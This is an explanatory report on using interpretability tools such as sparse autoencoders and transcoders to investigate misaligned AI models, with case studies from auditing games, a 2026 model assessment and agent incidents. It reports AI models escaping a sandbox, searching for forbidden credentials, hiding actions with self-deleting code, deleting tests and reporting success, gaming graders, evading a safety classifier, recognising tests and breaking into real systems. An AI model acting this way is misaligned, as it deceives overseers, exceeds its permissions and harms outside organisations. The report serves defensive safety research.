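Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath turned this idea into a simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). If every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best SAE with $N$ features learns only the $N$ most common concepts. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, a power law like the one Zhuo and colleagues measured.

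On this account, the remaining reconstruction error comes from a very large number of rare concepts and has no floor. Larger dictionaries would keep capturing more of these concepts, but each added concept would reduce the average error less than the one before.

#### Structure that sparse features cannot represent

The model may also hold information in forms that a short sum of directions cannot express. Gao and colleagues suggest that other kinds of structure, or plain noise, could explain the floor they found. Missing the noise would be harmless because it contains nothing to find, but non-linear structure could matter a great deal, and the developer would need a different tool to study it.

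These cases are hard to distinguish by the size of the error alone. According to earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite, a simple linear formula can predict much of an SAE's error from the original activation. That regularity does not show what the error represents.

#### Features on curved surfaces

Some concepts may vary continuously in several dimensions. The time of year, for instance, could be a position on a circle, with December next to January. An SAE can represent the circle with a few features, or divide it into many short arcs and give each arc its own feature. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs could keep lowering their loss a little by using dozens of features.

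This could use up a dictionary. Suppose that an SAE gives $n_i$ of its features to concept $i$, and that the loss on each concept falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where the most common concept was curved and the others were simple directions, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

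Real dictionaries may not behave this way. The circle in the experiment had a fixed radius, but real features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues added such variation, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension. They also searched Gemma Scope's SAEs for features with almost identical directions, which dividing a curve into arcs should produce, and found few. In the SAE they examined most closely, the near-duplicates were copies of dead features. They leave the question open, but their results suggest that curved surfaces are a minor part of the problem.

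A developer can partly test these explanations before training a very large dictionary, by training SAEs of several sizes on one layer and checking whether the error levels off as the SAEs get larger. If it does, the compute may be better used for examining suspect transcripts or for another method.

### Whether dangerous behaviour is more likely to be missed

A dictionary that captures 80% of a model's computation is probably less likely to include the mechanism behind a rare dangerous behaviour than it would be if the unexplained 20% were a random sample. In the simple model described above, a concept too rare for the dictionary is missing completely. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of how often they occur. Dangerous behaviour may also come with unusual text, as in the password request, or depend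 on abstract features in the middle layers, where Qwen's CLT had its largest errors.

However, a rare behaviour can depend on common concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, backdoors in code and producing biological weapons. These topics all appear in ordinary training text, even if the model never behaves in these ways. A model that lied to its developers might well use the same features that are active when it reads about lying.

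Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into features related to deception, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. A dictionary could have a feature for stories about deception but none for the model's own decision to deceive a user. The SAE missed the misaligned Haiku's hidden motive in a similar way.

Adding suspect transcripts to the training text, as suggested for the recording, improves these odds. Suppose a feature is active on one token in ten million in ordinary text but one in a thousand in the suspect transcripts. If those transcripts made up a tenth of the training text, the feature would be active on about one token in ten thousand, a thousand times as often as in ordinary text alone.

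This works only for behaviour that someone has already seen. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase or date, and no recorded text contains that trigger, the features for the behaviour may never be active in the training data. In that case, a dictionary of any size would fail to learn them, and the coverage scores would be just as high without them. It is reasonable to assume that the mechanism behind a hidden trigger is in the unexplained part of the computation until another method finds it.

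## Whether the explanation matches the model's own mechanism

A dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still compute it by a different mechanism from the model's. The coverage scores in the previous section would not detect this. To test faithfulness, researchers have to try inputs or internal changes that were not part of the dictionary's training.

### Circuits that agree only on familiar inputs

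Suppose an agent deletes a log file only when two features are both active. Feature $a$ represents "nobody is monitoring this task", and feature $b$ represents "this file is a record of my actions". The model computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. The two features always occur together in the dictionary's training text, so a transcoder can predict the result from $a$ alone.

| $a$ | $b$ | Model | Transcoder | Occurs in the training text |
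|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The transcoder has no reconstruction error on its training text, but an investigator who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the agent deletes any file when nobody is watching. Suppressing $b$ in the real model would expose the mistake, because the deletion would stop even though the transcoder predicts no change.

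Training can produce this kind of mismatch even when the correct circuit is easy to learn. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) used a tiny model that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly those neurons. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was copies of a single list, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognized this list and produced the whole answer at once. The model has no such mechanism, but the new feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three.

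Olah calls the note very preliminary. Still, agent transcripts repeat the same instructions many times, so a team that adds transcripts to its training text should remove the duplicates first.

He also tried a remedy, an extra loss that makes the transcoder respond to small changes in its input as the MLP block does:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

Each matrix $J$ describes how an output responds to small input changes, and $v$ is a random direction. This removed the memorized feature but left some others slightly distorted. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly propose that changing a whole replacement model should have the same effect as changing the original.

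### Changing a feature and checking the effect

An attribution graph implies predictions about the original model. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a certain word, then suppressing A should weaken all three. Ameisen and colleagues test such a path as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. Change feature A, and calculate what this does to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers.
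3. Hold those outputs at their new values, keep the attention patterns fixed, and let the later layers run.
4. Compare B, C and the word's probability with the prediction.

The effect on B is almost guaranteed. With attention fixed, A's direct contribution to B comes from multiplying known weights, so the calculation used to draw the connection also gives the result of the test. Only the effects on C and the final word are really uncertain.

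Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, and its graph shows separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when researchers suppressed features, but it was a poor guide to the new value. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 would. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

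Šekrst and Geld point out that this kind of test is partly independent of the transcoder. The features belong to the transcoder, but the researchers measure the effects in the original model, and a false explanation would tend to predict effects that do not appear there.

### How well the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the test on 20 prompts, removing every feature in the graph one at a time and measuring how much each later feature changed. The effects had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 means the graph ranked every effect correctly. This makes the graph a good guide to which features to test. But the comparison ignored signs, so if the graph showed one feature promoting another when it actually suppressed it, that would still have counted as a success.

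In a harder test, the researchers made the same change in the 18-layer model and in the feature-based copy used to build its graphs, then compared how all the activations shifted. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the shift became less accurate gradually, but its size could become completely wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the copy's divisors are fixed, whereas the original model's would adjust to the change.

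Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct activations better. A developer therefore can't assume that more training compute will produce a more faithful explanation. The example model also has 61 layers, which leaves more room for errors to build up. A team with a long path to test should intervene at several points along it instead of only at the start.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check that needs no hypothesis about any particular feature. The team replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders in three ways: one at a time, all together with each transcoder reading the original model's activations, and all together with each reading activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders. A perfectly faithful replacement would score about the same each time. Before anyone spends a day on a graph, the team could treat a large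 gap between the scores as a warning that the replacement is unfaithful.

### The argument that CLTs skip steps

CLTs may be biased towards unfaithful explanations, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post that later became an ICML paper.

A CLT feature can write to every later layer, and the sparsity penalty hardly discourages it from doing so. The penalty depends on the combined length of all the directions the feature writes. If it writes with equal strength $w$ to $N$ layers, that length is

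$$\sqrt{N w^2} = \sqrt{N}\,w$$

A feature that writes to 16 layers therefore incurs about four times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while 16 separate features would incur 16 times the penalty. In a CLT that keeps a fixed number of features active, the extra layers add no penalty. An early feature that writes the final result directly can lower the training loss, even if the model reached that result through several steps.

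The researchers built a two-layer model to show that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a model's results without matching its mechanism. The model takes four yes-or-no inputs and answers "true" if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed everything perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table in the first layer. In the real model, however, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered both steps.

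The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contributions to the most likely next token came from the first two layers.

The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and it had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorization.

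#### Objections and later evidence

The post came from a one-week project, and its researchers list several weaknesses. A lookup table is easy with 16 inputs but may be infeasible for a realistic problem. Nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence, so the CLT could be right and the transcoders' extra steps could be artifacts.

One commenter asked for a test on inputs outside the training data, and added that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions there. The researchers replied that two different procedures can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The commenter's standard is enough for a developer who wants to predict what the model will do. But a developer who wants to know whether the model considered deceiving someone before giving an innocent-looking answer needs an explanation that matches the model's intermediate steps.

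Zhuo and colleagues later found partial support in a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Their CLT used about as many features in the third layer as in the middle layers, although the third layer is much easier to reconstruct, and they explain this with the same argument. But the number of features still peaked in the middle layers, so this CLT had not collapsed into its first layer as the one for GPT-2 seemed to. In Anthropic's perturbation tests, ordinary transcoders were also about as faithful as CLTs in the direction of their effects. The bias is probably real, but it is unclear how much of a large model's computation it hides.

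An obvious fix is to penalize each layer's direction separately. Another commenter tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how features were spread across layers. Letting each feature write to only about five layers would also prevent long jumps. On the example model, this limit would cut training compute from 370,000 to about 70,000 GPU-hours, but the researchers had not tested whether it makes the circuits more faithful.

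Until someone finds a tested fix, a short path in a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model took few steps. To check, the team can build a second graph with ordinary transcoders and look for intermediate features that the CLT lacks. If it finds one, it can block the information passing from that feature's layer to the later layer in the original model. The behaviour should fail if the later layer depends on the intermediate result.

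### What the graphs leave out about attention

Even a perfectly faithful transcoder would explain only the MLP blocks. Standard graphs and the tests described above both take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot show how Haiku attended to "Sally" after the second "Aunt", or how it identified 1945 as the correct option in the multiple-choice question.

#### Explaining where a head looks

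Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both examples. An attention block contains many heads, each of which scores earlier tokens to decide where to look. The score compares the activation at the current token, $x_q$, with the one at an earlier token, $x_k$:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

If an SAE writes each activation as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for the offsets and reconstruction errors. A pair with activities $a_i$ and $a_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ contributes

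$$a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

With 300 active features on each token, one head has 90,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens, so researchers read only the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, to find which heads are worth reading.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, an earlier group of heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the scores of those heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3 to 10% of all heads. With the other heads' attention held fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that some heads compensate when others fail.

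In the multiple-choice example, better attention analysis showed that heads attended to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers could not work out how the model had computed the feature, because error nodes, which represent activity the reconstruction failed to capture, hid the inputs from the question.

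The method uses an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, which would take about 8,800 GPU-hours for the example model at a million features per layer. With this setup, the connections through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study. Tokens also compete for a head's attention, and the method doesn't automatically show why a head attended to one token and not the others.

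#### Behaviour beyond the original prompt

An attention head can look simple on one prompt and do something broader on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the multiple-choice head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its most strongly activating examples. The head seemed to pick out whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat.

Another head linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, they found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, which no single example had shown.

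Other groups have tried to make attention easier to read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) split the space in which heads compare tokens into a few readable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens, and computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. Retraining could change the behaviour that the developer wants to explain, so this method would suit a model still in development better than one under investigation.

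These methods partly close the gap for short prompts. Kamath and colleagues' examples are a few lines long, while an agent may look back over tens of thousands of tokens for an instruction. A team can use the methods on the shortened transcripts described earlier, but some explanations will probably stop at an attention head.

### What testing adds to the schedule

Interventions take very little compute. One pass through a 10,000-token transcript takes the example model about 1.3 GPU-seconds at half its peak speed. Suppose an explanation has five steps, and the team tests each at five strengths and over ten ranges of layers, then repeats every test with 20 random sets of features for comparison. This comes to 5,250 passes, or about two GPU-hours.

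People's time is harder to estimate. Someone has to decide what each step predicts, choose a contrasting prompt and work out what a failed prediction means. The random sets also have to be comparable to the group under test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* draws the same number of features from each layer as that group has, and excludes features that belong to any labelled group.

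Assuming one analyst can test an explanation in a day, testing would double the total time. The twenty analysts in the earlier estimate would need another two weeks to test the 200 or so good explanations from their first two weeks of reading. If more detailed tests took an analyst a week per explanation, they could test only 40 in those two weeks. They should start with the explanations that would affect the developer's decision.

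### Matching the test to the claim

Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation "very coarse". They usually change a whole group of features and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. That is enough to support only some of the claims an investigator might make.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Features for "nobody is monitoring" affect whether the agent deletes the log | Suppress the group and compare with random groups |
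| The model uses a certain concept as an intermediate step | Replace the concept and predict the new answer, as with Texas and California |
| The model recited its answer without intermediate steps | Compare CLT and transcoder graphs, then block the suspected steps |
| A rule holds for every input of a certain kind | Try the whole range, or a large planned sample |
| The mechanism will operate in new situations | Predict the size of effects in episodes kept out of the analysis |

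Coarse tests can support the first two claims because irrelevant features are unlikely to produce a large, specific effect. The other claims concern what is absent or what happens in untested cases. For one head that seemed to look for the odd one out, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities, one of them foreign, as belonging to a country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name drew more on the foreign city than on any of the others, but the odd-one-out rule explained only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text.

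A coarse test can also succeed when the proposed mechanism is missing. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, represents a planned rhyme at the line break before it writes the next line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated their intervention on small open models and got a curve of the same shape, but found no features for the planned word at the line break. The conclusion drawn from the same kind of intervention also depended on how the researchers searched for features, since one method found features close to the output and another found planning features.

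## What has been learned inside models in days or weeks

Few people have published findings from examining a large model's internals under a deadline. The known cases come from a staged exercise in 2025, Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models, and investigations of AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems. The investigators in all these cases had partial interpretability tools or none.

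### A planted objective

Anthropic originally built the misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has a hidden interest in reward-model flaws, for an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). One group trained the model, and four other teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, had three days to find out what was wrong with it.

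Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

The game doesn't show how much the SAE helped on its own, because the team that failed had neither the training data nor the weights. The data included documents describing the reward-model flaws, so anyone who found them had most of the answer. An SAE can make such documents easier to find, since the same feature may be active on an odd answer and on the text that explains it. The automated audits described earlier are consistent with this, because the SAE helped only when it had been trained on text that included the documents.

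The teams also had two advantages that a worried developer would lack. They could be fairly sure there was something to find, because the organizers had planted it. The tools were ready, so the teams spent the three days using them rather than recording activations or training a dictionary.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, because of its skill at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, describes in detail how Anthropic used interpretability in assessing the model for release.

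The researchers had one SAE, which they had trained on a post-training snapshot, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used it on several early versions of the model. They also had an activation verbalizer, the half of an NLA that generates the explanations, and a collection of steering directions. All these methods came from Anthropic's earlier work.

Anthropic does not give the size of the SAE or the compute it took. On the example model, an SAE with a million features and an NLA would together take about 850 GPU-hours, not counting the NLA's first stage. That is roughly 0.2% of the estimate for the smaller CLT.

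In some cases the researchers calculated which SAE features mattered most for a particular output. A standard way to do this is

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,\left(W^{dec}_i \cdot \nabla_x\, y\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $W^{dec}_i$ is its direction, and $y$ is the model's score for the output. The gradient $\nabla_x\, y$ describes how $y$ responds to small changes in the activation $x$. The result estimates how much $y$ would fall without the feature. A single backward pass covers every feature, so a 10,000-token transcript would take the example model about three GPU-seconds at half of peak speed. But it only ranks the features at one layer and does not show what activated them.

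#### The 24-hour check

Before staff could use an early version of the model in coding agents, a team from alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to look for serious misalignment. They ran about a dozen tests in parallel, most of them behavioural, such as replaying a week of real coding requests. Only one test clearly relied on the model's internals. It was a version of Anthropic's automated audit in which the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

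Steering of this kind doesn't need a dictionary. In later experiments, Anthropic made the directions from pairs of similar prompts, one describing a test and the other not, and subtracted the average activations:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{test}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{no test}]$$

Two hundred pairs of 500-token prompts total 200,000 tokens, which one node could process in about 15 seconds at Goodfire's recording speed. Even a developer starting from nothing could prepare this in a day, but someone would have to check that the direction represents testing and not some other difference between the prompts.

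The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards. One early version, when asked to escape from a sandbox (an isolated computer), did so and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Others searched for credentials they were not supposed to have.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed this. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long agent sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, and the time limit encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. The company's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Even at one in a million, a sample of 100,000 transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of including one. A better dictionary would have helped only if someone had applied it to a transcript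 that contained the behaviour.

#### Searching transcripts with a list of features

Anthropic also used the SAE to look for suspicious episodes in the transcripts from post-training. The procedure was as follows:

1. Researchers listed concepts of interest, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated system found features for them by comparing texts with and without each concept.
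2. At intervals, the team took a sample of transcripts and recorded the highest activity of each feature anywhere in each transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value would be in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team dropped groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People read the transcripts in the most concerning groups.

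In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered doing this. The tool was missing because of a bug in the training environment, which the researchers found through the flag and which might have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

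The third step must produce many false alarms. If the list contained 50 unrelated features, each with a 1% threshold, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one. Long transcripts would do so more often because each feature has more tokens on which to reach a high value. The method therefore depends on the later filtering, and Anthropic does not report how many real problems the filter discarded. The method also works only for concepts that the SAE had learned and someone had put on the list.

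#### Signs of concealment

The researchers examined two coding sessions in which early versions of the model appeared to cover up what they had done. In one, the model could not edit certain files, so it put code that would run with higher privileges into a configuration file. It designed the code to erase itself afterwards and added a comment giving a harmless reason for this, that it would keep later file comparisons clean.

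But features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbalizer described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This internal evidence was useful because the text alone could be read as innocent.

In the other session, the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and widened the confidence interval so the answer would not look suspicious. A reader could already see this in the model's written reasoning, so the features for avoiding suspicion mostly confirmed it.

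No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the first step was an accident. That may well be right, but the absence of an active feature is weaker evidence than the presence of one, because the SAE could lack the relevant feature or the information could be at another layer.

Researchers can also misread an active feature. In a third session, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's explanations presented the workaround as legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features showed the model was circumventing a check, but not that it considered this wrong. The same caution applies to the two apparent cover-ups, because a manipulation feature might be active on self-deleting code simply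 because such code is common in malware.

#### When amplifying a feature stops the behaviour

Steering gave some of the clearest results, though not always the expected ones. In one session, the user asked the model to submit a signed code change, which required credentials it didn't have. The model searched for them, eventually trying to read them from the memory of the program that supervised it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points.

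When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and tried ordinary methods. When they strongly amplified it, the model also stopped searching, but because it refused the task as unsafe. In some other sessions, moderate amplification made the bad action more common and stronger amplification prevented it. The researchers suspect the feature represents both the idea of the action and a negative judgment of it.

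A team in a hurry could easily misread such a feature by testing it at only one steering strength. It should also read a sample of the resulting text, because a count of bad actions would not show whether the model refused the action or never considered it.

In another experiment, the researchers took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before that point. They then let the model continue many times while steering it with different directions. Directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration or careful thinking had the opposite effects. Consistent with the steering results, activity along the positive directions was higher just before destructive actions in sessions without steering.

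The researchers had much less success explaining why post-training had made some bad behaviours more common. The effects of individual features often changed during training, so a change in a feature's activity did not explain a change in behaviour. They sometimes found a cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. This is probably the best first step for a developer trying to trace a behaviour's origin, since a text search needs no dictionary.

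#### Awareness of tests and graders

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would otherwise. To find out how often Mythos Preview recognized a test without mentioning it, the researchers removed scenarios that openly referred to testing. They then applied the verbalizer to one token per turn, the colon just before the model's response, where they found that the model often stores information about its coming response. A language model checked whether the verbalizer's explanation mentioned an evaluation.

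The measured rate of test awareness depends on whether one counts turns, conversations or full audits. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Unspoken awareness appeared in 29% of conversations and in a majority of full audits, although each audit could include several conversations and some ended with an open discussion of testing. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions showed any awareness.

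Reading a single token per turn kept the work small. One explanation of up to 500 tokens for each of 2,700 turns comes to at most 1.35 million output tokens.

The large difference between audits and real sessions suggests that the verbalizer detects something real. It could still exaggerate the rate in audits because their scenarios are more dramatic. In one, a user tries to buy enriched uranium, and an NLA might describe any such conversation as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes sessions could produce more false positives than the ordinary coding sessions did. A second detector, built from the difference in activations between paired prompts, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

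The researchers also repeated the audits on an early version of the model while suppressing directions related to testing, monitoring and behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through cooperation with harmful requests, while deception hardly changed. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects, so the increase did not come only from disturbing the model. For a developer, this experiment may be more useful than the estimate of how often the model notices a test, because it shows how much noticing affects the test results.

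The verbalizer's explanations also suggested that the model sometimes considered how a grader would judge its work. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", which was set to true but had no function in the program. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a checker.

In another task, the model had to repair five failing tests without changing any test files. Its repair broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explanations referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, while the written reasoning never did. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found no evidence of grader awareness in the SAE. They suspected that the SAE was too small to learn the concept. If so, a team with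 only the SAE would have missed the apparent grader awareness. The researchers did not test whether this apparent awareness affected what the model did.

Anthropic published the assessment on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The whole assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time, but Anthropic did not report there how many of those hours went into interpretability. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability again indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive.

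### Investigations after incidents

A team investigating an incident has an advantage over a team doing a release assessment, because it already knows that something happened and often has the transcript. Even so, the 2026 investigations relied mostly on text and on rerunning the models.

#### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026. The tests should have run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to some of them. Staff had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems.

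On 30 July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September. After a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

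In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

To test this, the researchers stopped the transcript at chosen points, edited the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The researchers also showed individual tool outputs to fresh copies of the model without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

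The interpretability evidence played a smaller part. It "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes did not match its internal state or overstated its confidence. It also weakly suggested that an internal research model involved in another incident had rationalized the evidence to continue. Both results support the conclusion Anthropic reached by rerunning the models, but neither would be convincing alone.

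Evidence independent of the model's own account would have been valuable here. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An internal signal might be less vulnerable to this error, but one that remained weak after a long investigation would make a poor alarm.

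Once again, it took repeated attempts to find the relevant episodes. The first search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. They then filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that remained, and found no other incident of similar severity. Running an SAE over that many transcripts would have been a very large job, whereas the three main incidents consisted of six runs in total.

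#### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, said the company was analysing this incident in depth. In its September assessment, the company left the incident out and promised to assess it later. About five weeks passed between AISI's disclosure on 4 August and that assessment. That would be ample time to train a one-layer SAE, so compute is unlikely to be the main cause of such delays.

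#### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour, including one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an AI safety group that evaluates AI systems.

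The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. The investigators had about 285 transcripts on the first two visits. For the third, they received a much more complete set, about 1,300 in total, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning.

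Neither of these main sources contained activations. The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not do what Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and rerun those agents from a chosen point.

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read. The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading analysis.

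METR found that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat. Many also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people. The agents' actions and messages support much of this account. The conclusion about whom they meant to deceive depends more on what they wrote, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July.

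If the investigators had been allowed to run the model, they could plausibly have recorded one layer of its internals during the investigation. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, or 6.5 billion in all, and the model was the size of the example model, ten nodes running at Goodfire's speed could record one layer in about 13 hours and produce 93 TB of data. Very long texts would slow this down. The investigators would still have needed a dictionary for that model or time to train one.

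Missing text would also have been a problem, because recovering activations requires the complete text and most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% also contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. Where the agent had actually read the falsified output, the activations would still be correct, but an investigator comparing them with the agent's actions could draw the wrong conclusion.

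According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Under its new agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, METR has eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts and employees.

### Narrow questions and partial tools

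The cases differ greatly in how much the model's internals contributed.

| Case | Time | Internal evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game | 3 days | SAE features | One of several methods that revealed the objective |
| Mythos Preview, first check | 24 hours | Steering against test awareness | Part of a check that missed the worst behaviour |
| Mythos Preview, full assessment | Six weeks from internal use to publication | One-layer SAE, verbalizer, steering | Signs of concealment and awareness of graders |
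| Anthropic's incidents | About seven weeks | Analyses of activations | Weak support for conclusions from rerunning the models |
| OpenAI's incident | Six days on site | None among the main sources | None |

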